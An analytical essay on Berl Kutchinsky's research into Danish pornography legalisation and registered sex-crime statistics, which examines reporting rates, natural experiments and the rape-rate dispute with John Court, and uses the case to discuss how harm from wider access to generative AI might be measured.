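# Kutchinsky's Danish pornography study and the measurement of harm when access to generative AI widens

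## What Denmark changed, and why it is compared with AI

Denmark lifted its ban on pornographic writing in 1967 and its ban on pornographic pictures on 1 July 1969. It was the first country to do either. Opponents warned that crime would follow. Berl Kutchinsky, a criminologist at the University of Copenhagen, compared police figures from before and after and found that registered sex crimes had not risen. His work became the best-known attempt to determine whether recorded harm changes when something restricted becomes easy to get, and whether any change can be attributed to the new access.

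The same question now comes up about generative AI, software that produces text, images or video on request. Some of what it can produce is illegal, and the Danish case is easy to cite against predictions that wider access will bring more harm. Judging that argument requires distinguishing how much material circulates, how many offences people commit, and how many offences the police record. Any of these can change while the others stay the same, and police statistics measure only recorded offences.

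### How the bans ended

The Danish criminal code of 1930 punished anyone who published or distributed "indecent" writings, pictures or objects. By the mid-1960s, court cases over a painter's work and over *Fanny Hill*, an eighteenth-century erotic novel, had started a public debate about the rule. In December 1964 the justice minister referred the matter to Straffelovrådet, a standing council of criminal-law experts. The Supreme Court acquitted in the *Fanny Hill* case the following April, and publishers then brought out many more books that tested the limits of the law. Meanwhile, the council asked doctors, psychologists, sociologists and teachers whether pornography was harmful. A majority of the council recommended lifting the ban on writings and, with some doubt, keeping the ban on pictures (Straffelovrådet, 1966).

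Folketinget, the Danish parliament, agreed in the spring of 1967 by 159 votes to 13. The committee on the bill gave its reasons in Folketinget's *Betænkning over forslag til lov om ændringer i borgerlig straffelov* (1967): freedom to write and read, a wish to take the drama out of the subject, and the trouble courts had applying the rule. The legislators thought of the reform as something like a trial run, since the committee endorsed the council's expectation that the authorities would watch what happened and reopen the question if experience gave cause. The committee wanted particular attention paid to whether descriptions of sadism spread.

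Two years later Knud Thestrup, the Conservative justice minister, proposed to legalize pornographic pictures as well. Publishers were reporting weak sales of pornographic books since the ban had ended and, according to The Local Denmark's *Denmark legalized pornography 50 years ago* (2019), Thestrup hoped that legal pictures would lose their appeal too. *Første behandling af forslag til lov om ændring i borgerlig straffelov* (1969), Folketinget's transcript of the first reading on 23 January, records a member named Bøgholm objecting that pictures affect people more directly than texts and might turn latent sadism into action. Thestrup replied that everything pointed to no increase in crime. He said that most other offences in Copenhagen had risen since texts were legalized while sexual offences had not, but he would not say that legalization had anything to do with this.

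Ellen Strange Petersen, from Thestrup's own party, worried less about the people who would look at the pictures than about the young women and men who would pose for them. She also repeated a warning from that day's debate on narcotics that parliament could not go back once it had legalised something.

Parliament passed the law on 30 May 1969, according to the Danish history *Da pornoen blev fri*, and it took effect on 1 July. Selling pornographic pictures to anyone under 16 remained an offence. Folketinget's *Betænkning over forslag til lov om ændring i borgerlig straffelov* (1969) explains that Thestrup, with the committee's agreement, had postponed the starting date from 1 April to coincide with a new film-censorship law and with police by-laws against offensive window displays. Because three sets of rules changed on the same day, it is hard to attribute a later change in behaviour to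 only one of them.

Thestrup's forecast about demand proved inaccurate, at least at first. *Incorporation of the Transgressive*, by the film historian Thorsen, puts erotic books at about 75,000 volumes a year at the start of the decade and 1.4 million in 1967, with a decline after the repeal. Pictures did not follow the same pattern. Thestrup admitted in his memoirs that abolition had "caused a wave of pornographic pictures", and Kutchinsky estimated around New Year 1970 that Denmark had 100 to 120 pornography shops, some 60 of them in Copenhagen. Within four years Kutchinsky had concluded that the Danish wave peaked in 1969.

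The 1969 law made no exception for sexual pictures of children, so selling them became legal too, as the government acknowledged in a later bill, Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af straffeloven* (1994). Such pictures are now classed as child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which covers sexual images of children whether photographed, altered or wholly synthetic. Abusing a child to photograph the abuse remained a crime throughout, but prosecutors often struggled to establish who had taken a picture, or in which country. Members of the Christian People's Party, among them Krogh, Christensen and Møller (1979), pressed for a ban in *Forslag til Lov om ændring af borgerlig straffelov*, and the government introduced its own bill two weeks later. The law of 16 June 1980 banned commercial sale and distribution, but possession stayed legal into the 1990s.

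### Kutchinsky and the American commission

Kutchinsky (1935–1995) spent much of his career on this episode and what followed. He wrote his first report, *Studies on Pornography and Sex Crimes in Denmark* (1970), for the United States Commission on Obscenity and Pornography. Congress funded the Commission, and President Lyndon Johnson set it up to study, among other things, whether pornography leads to crime. Its September 1970 report recommended repealing the laws that restricted sexual material for consenting adults. The Senate rejected the report's findings by 60 votes to 5, and President Richard Nixon rejected them too.

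The Commission reported only fifteen months after Danish shops could first legally sell pornographic pictures, so the study that made Kutchinsky known had very little data from after the change. Over the next two decades he extended the data series and added Sweden, West Germany and the United States. He was still defending the work in 1992, when he replied somewhat heatedly to an American reviewer in *The Politics of Pornography Research* and complained that others had misreported it.

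Kutchinsky's approach was unusual because he studied a whole country. Psychologists had mostly worked in the laboratory. The University of Hawaii's *Real-life World Effects of Pornography* describes them showing film clips to volunteers, usually students, and then giving them questionnaires or some artificial task. Researchers can control who sees what in a laboratory, but such experiments cannot show whether anyone later commits a crime.

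### Reading a before-and-after comparison

The Danish reform is a natural experiment, which is a change that researchers did not arrange but can study by comparing the periods before and after it, or the groups it did and did not affect. For example, when a town closes a bridge for repairs, local shopkeepers can compare their sales during the closure with those of the month before.

Learning anything from the comparison requires some idea of the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the change. Nobody ever observes it. For example, a person who takes a painkiller and feels better an hour later has to guess from earlier headaches whether this one would have passed anyway.

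Crime figures can change even when the number of offences committed does not. A registered offence is one that the police know of and have recorded, such as a bicycle theft that the owner reports and an officer writes up. The dark figure consists of the offences that are never registered, such as the theft of an old bicycle whose owner just buys another. The split between the two depends on reporting readiness, meaning how likely victims and witnesses are to report an offence and the police are to record it. If insurers begin to demand a police report before they pay, registered thefts will jump even though thieves steal no more than before.

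The arithmetic is simple. If people commit C offences and a share r of them reaches the register, the statistics show

R = r × C.

If 1,000 offences occur and 30 per cent are reported, the register shows 300. If the share reported falls to 20 per cent, the register shows 200, a drop of a third, even though offenders' behaviour has not changed. A society that is growing more relaxed about sex might well report fewer minor sexual offences, so this could have happened in Denmark in the 1960s.

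The material itself could change offending in two opposite ways. Substitution means that people use the material instead of committing an offence, so wider access lowers offending. Escalation means that using the material leads some people to offend, so wider access raises offending. Both can happen at once in different people, so a flat crime rate could mean either that the material has no effect or that the two effects cancel out.

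Difference-in-differences is the usual way to get closer to the counterfactual. The researcher compares the change in a group exposed to a new condition with the change in a group that was not. Suppose a town installs speed cameras and its yearly crashes fall from 50 to 40, while crashes in a similar town without cameras fall from 45 to 39. The estimated effect is

(40 − 50) − (39 − 45) = −4,

so the cameras get credit for four fewer crashes, and not for ten. The method assumes that the two towns would have moved in parallel had neither installed anything. Thestrup's remark about Copenhagen was a rough version of the same idea, with other crimes in the role of the second town.

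### What "access" means for an AI model

Restricted generative content is output that the law or a provider's rules forbid. The two can differ, since a company may refuse to write legal erotic fiction. The law also changes. In *Forslag til lov om ændring af straffeloven, retsplejeloven og lov om Offerfonden*, Hummelgaard (2025), then Danish justice minister, proposed punishing realistic computer-generated sexual material showing minors, even where a viewer can tell that a computer made it. Anklagemyndigheden, the Danish prosecution service, lists the law as in force from 1 July 2025, exactly fifty-six years after Denmark legalised pornographic pictures. The bill also targeted fake sexual images of real people. These are a form of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which is any sexual image of a real person made or shared without that person's consent.

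How firmly anyone can restrict such output depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers and users reach it through a website or app, so the provider can log requests, filter them, or withdraw the service.

When a model has open weights, anyone can download its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They can then run and alter the model, and no one can recall it. The image generator Stable Diffusion came out with open weights in 2022.

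Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a narrower purpose, using far less data and computing power than the original training. A hobbyist can use it to teach an open image model a particular drawing style or a particular person's face.

Strange Petersen's claim of "no way back" was too strong for Denmark, where parliament reversed part of the reform in 1980. It is also too strong for hosted models, but it is almost literally true for open weights.

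### The comparison, and what has to hold

Someone who accepts the comparison would argue that in 1969 serious people believed pornography would lead some men to commit sexual crimes, and set out a plausible mechanism in parliament. Hundreds of young Christians marched through central Copenhagen that July. The state then went, on a known date, from confiscating pictures to letting kiosks sell them. If pornography had a strong effect of this kind, a change that large should have shown up in the crime figures, but the feared rise did not appear. On this view, today's forecasts of harm from AI output rely on the same kind of reasoning, usually with no better evidence, so the burden of proof should fall on those who make them.

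This argument is reasonable, but it overstates how far Denmark's experience contradicted informed opinion. Else-Merete Ross, a Social Liberal member, reminded Folketinget in 1969 that the experts the council consulted could not point to harmful effects from their own experience or the literature. The reform's results contradicted its opponents' fears but did not overturn an expert consensus, so they give little reason to discount one elsewhere.

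For the Danish finding to tell us anything about an AI release, four further things have to hold.

Measuring the effect of wider access requires a datable change. Denmark's law changed on 1 July 1969, but access had already been growing. K. Axel Nielsen, who had been justice minister in 1967, said in the January debate that pornographic pictures had spread widely across the country in the previous couple of years. Time's *Pornography: What Is Permitted Is Boring* reported that the government had deliberately stopped enforcing the old law, and that for several months any Dane over 16 had been able to buy what he liked. AI releases have exact dates, but they raise the same problem because measuring their effect means estimating marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools.

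The outcome has to be counted the same way throughout. The 1967 bill that legalised pornographic texts also removed offences from the sexual part of the criminal code, including one on homosexual prostitution, so a simple total of sex crimes could have fallen just because the law had changed. Kutchinsky insisted that he had left out the amended sections. Leaving them out corrects for the change in the law, but not for any change in people's willingness to report crimes. The problem is worse for AI-generated imagery, because some of the relevant offences are so new that there are no earlier figures to compare with.

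Measuring the effect also requires a comparison group, and the change applied to all of Denmark at once. Other countries are the obvious alternative, but Denmark's neighbours were partly exposed too. Thorsen cites estimates that smugglers took 50 to 60 per cent of the material produced in 1969 out of the country, some of it to Britain in lorries full of bacon. An AI model that people in every country can download on the same day leaves even fewer unexposed places to use as a comparison.

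Finally, the harm has to come from use of the material and not from making it. Figures on rape or indecent exposure are evidence about what viewers go on to do, not about what happened to the person in the picture. That was Strange Petersen's worry, and it decided the matter in 1980. Rasmussen (1979), in *Forslag til lov om ændring af borgerlig straffelov*, conceded as justice minister that the effects of banning child pornography were uncertain, but proposed the ban anyway because protecting children from abuse in front of the camera had to weigh most. Similarly, when somebody generates a fake nude of a classmate and passes it round, the classmate is harmed whether or not anyone who sees it commits another offence.

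## Registered sex crimes in Denmark, 1959 to 1970

Kutchinsky reported the Copenhagen figures in two studies, published in the American commission's technical reports in 1971 and the *Journal of Social Issues* in 1973. In the first, he tracked six categories of heterosexual sex crime in the city's police records from 1959 to 1969 and found strong decreases. In the second, he extended the series to 1970 and used eight categories. He also tracked rape, which by his account neither rose nor fell while pornography became easy to get.

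The decreases were therefore in lesser offences. People who cite the Danish result often omit that qualification, as the Australian psychologist John Court complained. In *Trends in the reporting of minor sexual offences in Australia and overseas*, Court (1981) pointed out that a label covering both knifepoint rape and nude sunbathing explains little.

The American commission dropped a second qualification, that the Danish data covered only registered offences. Court (1979), in *Social and Personal Impact of Pornography*, quotes the commission's conclusion that wider availability in Denmark had been "accompanied by a decrease in the incidence of sexual crime", but incidence means offences committed. Kutchinsky spent much of his effort on the difference between registered and committed offences.

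### One offence at a time

For each offence, Kutchinsky asked whether the law had changed, whether people had become less willing to report it, or whether people were really committing it less often. He supplemented the records with a survey of public attitudes and research on victims and the police.

Kutchinsky had good reason to consider each type of sex crime separately, because people's willingness to report may not have changed equally for all of them. A woman who saw a man expose himself in a park might have gone to the police in 1959 but ignored it in 1969, while a mother who learned that somebody had molested her daughter would probably have reported it in either year.

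Registered sex crimes per head fell by 46 per cent in Denmark as a whole between 1960 and 1970. In the equation R = r × C, if offences per head (C) had stayed the same, the share registered (r) would also have had to fall by 46 per cent, for example from 30 per cent to 16. That would be a large change in ten years, but it is conceivable for offences that leave no injury and that victims could come to see as a nuisance.

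Looking back in 1992, Kutchinsky wrote that his main hypothesis, that people had become less willing to report sex offences, had held up for every declining offence except two, peeping and physical sex offences against children. He thought the fall in those two was real. Anyone who cites Denmark as evidence that pornography reduces sex crime is therefore relying on the two exceptions, because on Kutchinsky's reading the other declines reflected a drop in reporting.

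Kutchinsky attributed part of the real decline to pornography, and in the 1973 study he named easy access to it as the most probable cause of the fall in offences against children. He argued by elimination. If neither the law nor people's readiness to report offences had changed, behaviour must have, and pornography was the obvious new thing in Copenhagen. But elimination rules out only the explanations that someone has tested, and much else was changing in Danish family and sexual life in the 1960s. His argument that offenders behaved differently is stronger than his argument that pornography was the reason.

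The peeping result is harder to assess because the register includes only peepers whom someone noticed and reported. A small shift in how people react when they notice one could therefore change the figures a lot. In 1976 Kutchinsky published the case history of one Copenhagen peeping Tom to illustrate how substitution might work. Court quotes him as saying that a single case is a very small sample and that he had "no intention of proving anything" with it.

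Kutchinsky's 391-page book on the Danish material, *Law, pornography and crime* (1999), came out four years after his death.

### The national figures

National figures come from *Kriminaliteten 1960* (Knudsen, 1973), a working paper from Statistics Denmark, the government's statistical office. It covers every offence against the criminal code that the police registered from 1960 to 1970, sorted into four broad groups. Up to 1968, it also separates towns of more than 5,000 people and their suburbs from smaller towns and rural districts.

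| Year | Sex crimes, whole country | Sex crimes, larger towns | Sex crimes, small towns and rural districts | Violent crimes, whole country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4,157 | 3,081 | 1,076 | 2,333 |
| 1961 | 4,674 | 3,695 | 979 | 2,339 |
| 1962 | 3,752 | 2,816 | 936 | 2,351 |
| 1963 | 4,364 | 3,118 | 1,246 | 2,483 |
| 1964 | 3,968 | 2,917 | 1,051 | 2,775 |
| 1965 | 4,316 | 3,090 | 1,226 | 2,961 |
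| 1966 | 4,210 | 3,164 | 1,046 | 2,901 |
| 1967 | 3,275 | 2,219 | 1,056 | 3,174 |
| 1968 | 3,060 | 2,177 | 883 | 3,309 |
| 1969 | 2,819 | – | – | 3,571 |
| 1970 | 2,461 | – | – | 3,726 |

Registered sex crimes fell from 121 to 65 per 100,000 people aged 15 and over, while violent crimes rose from 68 to 99 and property crimes nearly doubled, from 3,438 to 6,681. The police registered far more sex crimes than violent crimes in 1960, but fewer from 1968 on.

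The contrast with other crime means that whatever lowered the figure for sex crimes must have been particular to them. If the Danish police had become less diligent about paperwork in general, the figures for every type of crime would have fallen. Knudsen suspected that the police districts had begun to take more interest in the statistics, and that they might have become stricter about counting each offence in a case separately where they had once entered a whole series as one. The public also had a new reason to report thefts, because household insurance was spreading. The number of family policies rose from 779,000 in 1966 to 1,527,000 in 1970, and many insurers paid out after a police report. Both changes would have increased the number of registered offences.

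The drop in registered sex crimes could still have come from a change in people's willingness to report them, since people can become less willing to report a flasher in the same year that they become more willing to report a stolen moped.

The national total is also a poor measure of the gravest offences. Court gives a figure of 200 reports of rape and attempted rape in Denmark in 1960, about one in twenty of all registered sex crimes. Even if reported rapes had doubled over the decade, the total would still have fallen by more than a third. Kutchinsky therefore had to follow rape separately.

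### Most of the fall came before pictures were legal

From 1966 to 1970 registered sex crimes fell by 1,749. By the end of 1968 they had already fallen by 1,150, from 4,210 to 3,060. So

1,150 / 1,749 = 0.66,

and two thirds of the fall had happened before Danish shops could legally sell a pornographic picture.

Starting from 1966 does not distort the decline. The average for 1960 to 1966 is 4,206, practically the same as the 1966 figure, and the yearly figures swung widely over that period without a clear trend. The drop of 935 between 1966 and 1967 was hardly bigger than the drop of 922 between 1961 and 1962, when the pornography laws had not changed. But the figure rebounded by more than 600 within a year of the 1962 drop, whereas it never came back up after 1967.

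The yearly totals do not look like a response to a law that took effect partway through 1967, although those who credit legalisation can point out that written pornography became legal that year, just when the fall began. If registrations dropped in a single step from the 1966 monthly average (351 cases) to the 1968 average (255), the step would have to come in early March to produce the 3,275 cases registered in 1967. That is at or before the time parliament voted. A gradual decline would also fit the yearly totals, and monthly figures could settle the matter.

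The better reply is that access widened before the law changed, as a former justice minister had told parliament. Esses (1985) reports in *Field Data on Availability of Pornography and Incidence of Sex Crime* that erotica was freely available in Copenhagen from 1965 and pornography from about 1967 or 1968. Esses uses "pornography" only for violent or aggressive material and "erotica" for the rest.

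If erotica was freely available from 1965 and immediately took the place of offences, the figures for 1965 and 1966 should have been low. They were 4,316 and 4,210, both slightly above the average for the decade so far. Substitution could still explain the figures if the effect was delayed by a year or two, or if it began only once the volume of erotica was very large, which would fit 1967, when the output of erotic books reached 1.4 million. Both ideas are reasonable, but they allow an analyst to choose 1965, 1967 or 1969 as the date when access widened after seeing which fits the crime figures.

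A British government committee on obscenity, chaired by the philosopher Bernard Williams, objected to this in 1979, in a passage available online as Backlash's *Analysis of crime statistics*. The committee criticised Court for choosing 1964 and 1970 as the years when pornography spread in England, dates it considered arbitrary. It also complained that researchers studied crime statistics closely but described the availability of pornography only in very vague terms. By that standard the Danish case is better than the English one, since it has dates of legal changes and some estimates of output. But it has no yearly measure of what people bought or looked at, and without one the timing is weak evidence for either side.

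After the large drop in 1967, sex crimes fell by 7 per cent in 1968, 8 per cent in 1969 and 13 per cent in 1970, the first full year of legal pictures. This pattern matches what substitution predicts, but three figures are too few to establish a trend, especially in a series that used to change by a fifth from one year to the next.

### Town and country

The split between larger towns and the rest of the country allows a rough difference-in-differences. The early trade was concentrated in the cities, with about half of the shops in Copenhagen alone. If wider access lowered offending, towns should have seen the larger fall. Between 1966 and 1967 that is what happened:

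(2,219 − 3,164) − (1,056 − 1,046) = −945 − 10 = −955.

Registered sex crimes fell by 30 per cent in the larger towns and rose by 1 per cent in small towns and rural districts. Population growth does not explain the difference. Based on the population figures implied by Knudsen's rates, registered sex crimes per 100,000 people aged 15 and over fell from about 140 to about 97 in the larger towns and stayed at 74 elsewhere.

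The entire 1967 drop in registered sex crimes occurred where the new pornography was easiest to find. Taken at face value, this is the most striking evidence in the national statistics that pornography had an effect.

We can test such an estimate by repeating it for years in which nothing relevant changed. From 1961 to 1962, sex crimes fell by 879 in the larger towns and by 43 elsewhere, a difference of −836. From 1960 to 1961, the difference was +711. Neither difference has anything to do with pornography. The 1967 estimate of 955 cases is not much larger than these, so it is weak evidence of an effect.

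Averaging over several years removes some of the noise. In the larger towns, the yearly average fell 30 per cent, from 3,126 in 1960–66 to 2,198 in 1967–68. Elsewhere it fell 10 per cent, from 1,080 to 970. The decline in the towns was therefore larger, and it lasted, but the figure for the countryside had also begun to fall by 1968, when it dropped to 883.

Violent crime gives a second test. Hardly anyone argued that erotic books would stop ordinary assaults, so violent crime should show no gap between town and country. But between 1966 and 1967 registered violence rose by 4 per cent in the larger towns and by 23 per cent elsewhere, a gap of 18 percentage points, compared with 31 for sex crimes. Whatever held down the towns' violence figures that year may also have held down their sex-crime figures, and could account for more than half of the apparent effect. The gap for property crime was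 much smaller (13 per cent against 15), so the cause was not a general slump in town policing.

Even a clear gap between the cities and the rest of the country would have several possible causes. Attitudes may have relaxed in the cities first, so that people there became less willing to report offences sooner than people elsewhere. Offences that parliament repealed, such as homosexual prostitution, would mostly have come to light in cities. City police forces may also have changed how they counted offences.

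Counting practices can have a large effect on registered crime. In 1961 the number of registered sex crimes rose by 517, with the entire increase in the larger towns. The number that the police cleared up jumped from 2,426 to 3,572 that year, then fell back to 2,428 the next. Because the statistics include offences that the police discover while investigating another case, a few arrested men confessing to long strings of earlier offences could have produced this temporary rise without any change in how often people offended. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the numbers, and it shows how few people may account for a swing of several hundred cases.

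Pornography also reached the countryside, so if it reduced offending there as well as in the towns, the difference between the two would understate its effect. Statistics Denmark stopped separating town from country after 1968 because a municipal reform redrew the boundaries, so the comparison ends just before the sale of pornographic pictures became legal.

### Did parliament repeal the missing crimes?

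Critics of the Danish research often argued that sex crimes fell because parliament had legalized some of them. This argument has some merit for the national total. Knudsen noted that the decline came mainly in the last four years of the decade and coincided with amendments that legalized some acts, though she added that this could hardly explain the whole fall.

The repealed offences include the pornography offences. The national total of sex crimes covers sections 208 to 229 and 232 to 234 of the criminal code, and section 234 banned indecent writings and pictures. A charge against a bookseller under that section in 1965 therefore counted as a sex crime. When parliament legalised texts in 1967 and pictures in 1969, such cases disappeared and the total fell accordingly. The 1967 act also abolished the offence of homosexual prostitution.

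Clearance figures indicate how much this could matter. Offences without a complaining victim mostly enter the register when the police catch someone, so the police clear nearly all of them at once. Court made the same observation about how prostitution is recorded, and he left it out of an Australian series because the numbers depend on police priorities. If repeal had removed many such cases from the Danish register, the share of sex crimes that the police cleared should have dropped sharply.

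The share of sex crimes that the police cleared fell too little for repealed offences with a known culprit to explain the whole drop in registered cases. In 1966 the police cleared 2,788 sex crimes, or 66 per cent. If all 1,749 cases lost by 1970 had been such offences, 2,788 − 1,749 = 1,039 cleared cases would have remained out of 2,461, or 42 per cent. The police actually cleared 1,518, or 62 per cent. In 1968, after most of the fall, the rate was still 66 per cent. If the other missing cases had the usual clearance rate, repealed offences would account for only about a fifth of the fall to 1970 and almost none of the fall to 1968.

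The estimate is crude because cases cleared in a given year include some from the year before, and clearance of the remaining offences may have changed for unrelated reasons. But it supports Knudsen's judgement and suggests that repeal accounted for only a small part of the change.

The objection fails for a simpler reason when applied to Kutchinsky's own figures. He replied to it in 1992 by quoting his earlier reports. His 1971 statistics left out every section of the criminal code that parliament had amended during the period, and in 1973 he stated that no legislative change could have excluded any act previously included in his eight categories. All eight categories also covered only heterosexual offences, so abolishing the offence of homosexual prostitution could not have affected them.

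Kutchinsky traced part of the confusion to the word "decriminalization". In 1987 the American psychologists Edward Donnerstein, Daniel Linz and Steven Penrod wrote that critics attributed the decrease to the "decriminalization" of offences once considered more serious. They meant that people had come to see the acts as less criminal. A reviewer, Steven Childress, took the word in its usual sense and wrote that the Danish studies had counted offences no longer on the statute book. Kutchinsky replied that the point as Donnerstein, Linz and Penrod meant it was not an objection to his work, because his own main hypothesis was that people had come to see the offences as less serious and so reported them less.

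The two senses overlap in practice, because a parliament that repeals several sexual offences also signals to citizens and police how seriously to take the ones that remain. Excluding the amended sections does not remove that effect, but the effect works through people's readiness to report offences, which Kutchinsky was already examining for each offence.

### Correlation and cause

The commission's second Danish study, by Richard Ben-Veniste, appeared in 1971 in the same volume of technical reports as Kutchinsky's. According to Esses, Ben-Veniste found a statistically significant decrease in reported sex crimes in Copenhagen between 1967 and 1969, meaning that a drop of that size would be unlikely if the figures were only varying at random. Statistical significance does not establish what caused the drop, or whether offences fell or only reports of them.

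The two studies were hardly independent, though people sometimes cite them together as if one confirmed the other. Kutchinsky described Ben-Veniste's report as brief, prepared under the same contract as his own research and in accord with it, and too early to deal with long-term developments. Both studies concerned the same city. Two years is also a short window for a series like this one. The national drop from 1961 to 1962 would have looked impressive too if the data had ended there.

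Esses reviewed both in 1985 and concluded that neither could identify a cause, because each only correlated two things that changed in the same years. Reported sex crimes in the police statistics were fairly stable from 1948 to 1966, then fell sharply until 1970. Esses thought the most appealing explanation was a mixture of more pornography, a more permissive attitude to sex, and many other unspecified factors.

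Growing permissiveness could explain the whole pattern even if pornography had no effect. A public that is more relaxed about sex buys more erotica, elects politicians who legalise it, and reports fewer minor indecencies to the police. Sales would then rise and registered offences fall without either causing the other. Permissiveness might also reduce actual offending, if it made willing partners easier to find. Separating the effects of permissiveness from those of pornography would require places or groups where attitudes changed but access to pornography did not, or the reverse, and 1960s Denmark offered no such comparison.

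It is also uncertain how stable the rate of sex crime was beforehand. *Kriminologi* (Hurwitz and Christiansen, 1971), a standard Danish textbook of the time, reports that convictions for sexual offences, relative to population, were clearly lower in 1959–60 than in 1950. These are national figures for convictions rather than reports to the police, so they do not contradict the flat Copenhagen series. But it would be rash to assume that the rate would have stayed constant without pornography.

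Hurwitz and Christiansen were even more sceptical of substitution. They argued that nobody can prove or disprove a claim that people commit fewer crimes than they "otherwise" would, because nobody can know what would otherwise have happened. This is fair for a single offender, but it goes too far as a general rule, since it would also rule out any conclusion about the effect of speed cameras or medicines, however good the comparison group.

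Their textbook offers some evidence on the opposite theory, escalation. The Danish jurist Louis le Maire went through the files of about 3,000 sex offenders from the 1930s and found two cases in which pornography might have played a part. He acknowledged that the authorities might not have been looking for such influences, though he thought they would have noticed a prominent one. A larger limitation is that pornography was illegal and fairly scarce when those men offended. His finding gives reason to doubt that pornography caused much sexual crime in the 1930s, but it cannot show what would happen once pornography was widely sold at kiosks.

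The same textbook describes an earlier Danish change in access that had a much clearer effect. In 1917 the government imposed heavy taxes on spirits. Annual consumption had been between six and nine litres of pure alcohol per person since the start of the century. With the new taxes, it dropped at once and stayed at less than half its former level for decades. Arrests for drunkenness fell to a third. Violent crime fell to less than half of its 1912–16 level, while property crime rose to a wartime peak.

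The alcohol tax case is also hard to interpret, because a world war was going on and the numbers for rape were too small to show clearly what had happened. But the tax cut consumption abruptly, statisticians knew by how many litres, and the offences most closely tied to drinking fell while theft rose. For pornography in the 1960s, there are only legal dates, a few estimates of book printings and a count of shops. The largest single drop in registered sex crimes also came two years before the law on pictures changed.

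## Rape rates in four countries, and the dispute with John Court

The fall in lesser offences in Copenhagen could not reassure people worried about rape, which is more serious and also easier to compare across countries. Court noted in 1981 that police forces everywhere record an offence called rape, but he could not assemble comparable figures on minor sexual offences even for the six Australian states. Definitions of rape also vary, but this matters less in comparing a country's rate with its own rate ten years earlier, provided its definition stays the same.

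Court and Kutchinsky therefore both used rape reports, and from the 1970s to the early 1990s they disagreed about how the number of reports had changed.

### Kutchinsky's four countries

*Pornography and rape* (Kutchinsky, 1991) compared rape rates in Denmark, Sweden, West Germany and the United States from about 1964 to 1984. Pornography had become easy to get in all four countries. In 1992, Kutchinsky extended parts of the comparison to 1989.

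| Country | When pornography became easy to get | Reported rape | Non-sexual violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Legal from 1969 | Steady until 1978; 50–60% higher in 1984 than in 1964 | 165% higher in 1984 than in 1964 |
| Sweden | Legal from 1970 | Steady until 1975; 50–60% higher in 1984 and 115% higher in 1989 than in 1964 | Almost 200% higher in 1984 and 261% higher in 1989 than in 1964 |
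| West Germany | Legal from 1973 | About 11 per 100,000 people from 1959 to 1983, then down to 8.0 by 1989 | Up 79% from 1971 to 1982, then falling |
| United States | Mid-1970s, when prosecutions stopped | Rose until 1980, then steady | Aggravated assault rose at the same pace until 1980; violence kept rising afterwards |

Danish police registered 5.5 rapes per 100,000 people in 1964 and 5.7 in 1974, five years after pornographic pictures became legal. West Germany's rate of 8.0 was the lowest it had ever recorded, at a time when pornography was spreading on video and television. Kutchinsky saw "no indication whatsoever" in the four countries that easy access to pornography had led to a substantial increase in rape.

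Reported rape did rise in three of the four countries. Kutchinsky claimed that in Denmark and Sweden it rose only some years after legalisation, and that it did not rise more than non-sexual violence in any of the four. The University of Hawaii's summary of his work wrongly states that non-sexual violent crime "essentially decreased" in the three European countries, when by his figures it far more than doubled in Denmark and Sweden. If violence had fallen while rape stayed level, the comparison would have counted against him.

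### Court's case

Court started from the complaint that pooled sex-crime totals hide the gravest offences. *Pornography and Sex-Crimes* (Court, 1977), a review of trends around the world, has a paragraph headed "Sex crimes represent too vague a category". He later found an example in South Australia, where reports of carnal knowledge (sex with someone under the age of consent) fell in the 1970s while reports of rape rose. From 1976–77 the police recorded more rapes than carnal knowledge offences.

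In 1981 he suggested that growing permissiveness could explain the divergence. Fewer minor offences reach the police, but sexual activity also increases, and some men come to expect it and turn violent when a woman refuses. Recorded minor offences therefore fall while serious ones rise. Court acknowledged that this explanation does not depend on pornography, though he thought pornography had probably contributed to the rise in serious offences.

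By 1984 Court had developed his case into a list of propositions, which Kutchinsky quotes. The first was that rape reports had increased in countries that had liberalised their pornography laws. Court supported it with rates from 1964 and 1974 for four countries and two cities. The second was that places with strict controls had seen no steep rise. His examples were Singapore, South Africa and Queensland, where reports rose by 69, 28 and 23 per cent respectively over the same ten years.

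Court's most interesting evidence came from a comparison within Australia between South Australia, where he regarded pornography as readily available, and Queensland, which he regarded as restrictive. Between 1970 and 1978, South Australia's rate of reported rape rose by about 1.5 per 100,000 people each year, while Queensland's did not rise. South Australia widened its legal definition of rape in 1976 to include oral and anal rape and rape within marriage, but Court replied that the increase had been steady since 1970. Annual reports had jumped from 52 to 91 well before the new law.

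But Court had also set a test for such findings. He wrote that if rape closely follows the general trend in violence, any link with a specific influence like pornography loses its predictive value. In South Australia the two rose together, with a correlation of 0.88 (1 would be a perfect correlation). In Queensland, serious assaults rose faster than in South Australia, but rape did not follow. Court found no consistent relationship between the two offences across the six states, so his test does not settle the dispute for either side.

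Court insisted in 1981 that his results did not contradict Kutchinsky's, since Kutchinsky himself had said that the Copenhagen decline did not extend to rape. They agreed on that point but disputed whether rape reports had risen after legalisation, and much of the argument about Denmark depended on one number.

### The Copenhagen figure

Court's 1984 table listed 8.88 reported rapes per 100,000 people in Copenhagen in 1964 and 16.32 in 1974, an increase of 84 per cent. Kutchinsky replied that the official figure for 1974 was 8.51, so there had been no increase. He had already made this point in 1985, and in 1992 he called such errors "fatal" to Court's argument.

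A misprint is unlikely, because Court had published the same rate in 1979. It was part of a series that rose from 14.60 in 1973 to 18.52 in 1976, which he credited to correspondence with the statistics branch of the Copenhagen police. Court's 1974 rate was based on 94 reports, which implies a population of about 576,000. Kutchinsky, who also cited the Copenhagen police, gave a rate that implies 49 reports for the same population. The two counts may have covered different offences or districts, but Kutchinsky did not explain the difference.

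The national figures are more useful because the law changed for the whole country. Court's 1979 table gives 259 reports nationally in 1964 and 287 in 1974, or 5.49 and 5.69 per 100,000. Even if reports in Copenhagen did rise from 61 to 94, those in the rest of Denmark fell slightly, from 198 to 193. Kutchinsky reasonably wondered why Court in 1984 had used figures for the city and not the country.

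Kutchinsky was less careful about Sweden. Court had reported a 41 per cent increase for Stockholm. Kutchinsky had no 1964 figure for the city, so he answered with a national increase of 8 per cent, which does not show that Court was wrong about Stockholm. He then argued that the only two countries to have legalised all forms of pornography had seen smaller increases than Singapore, South Africa and Queensland.

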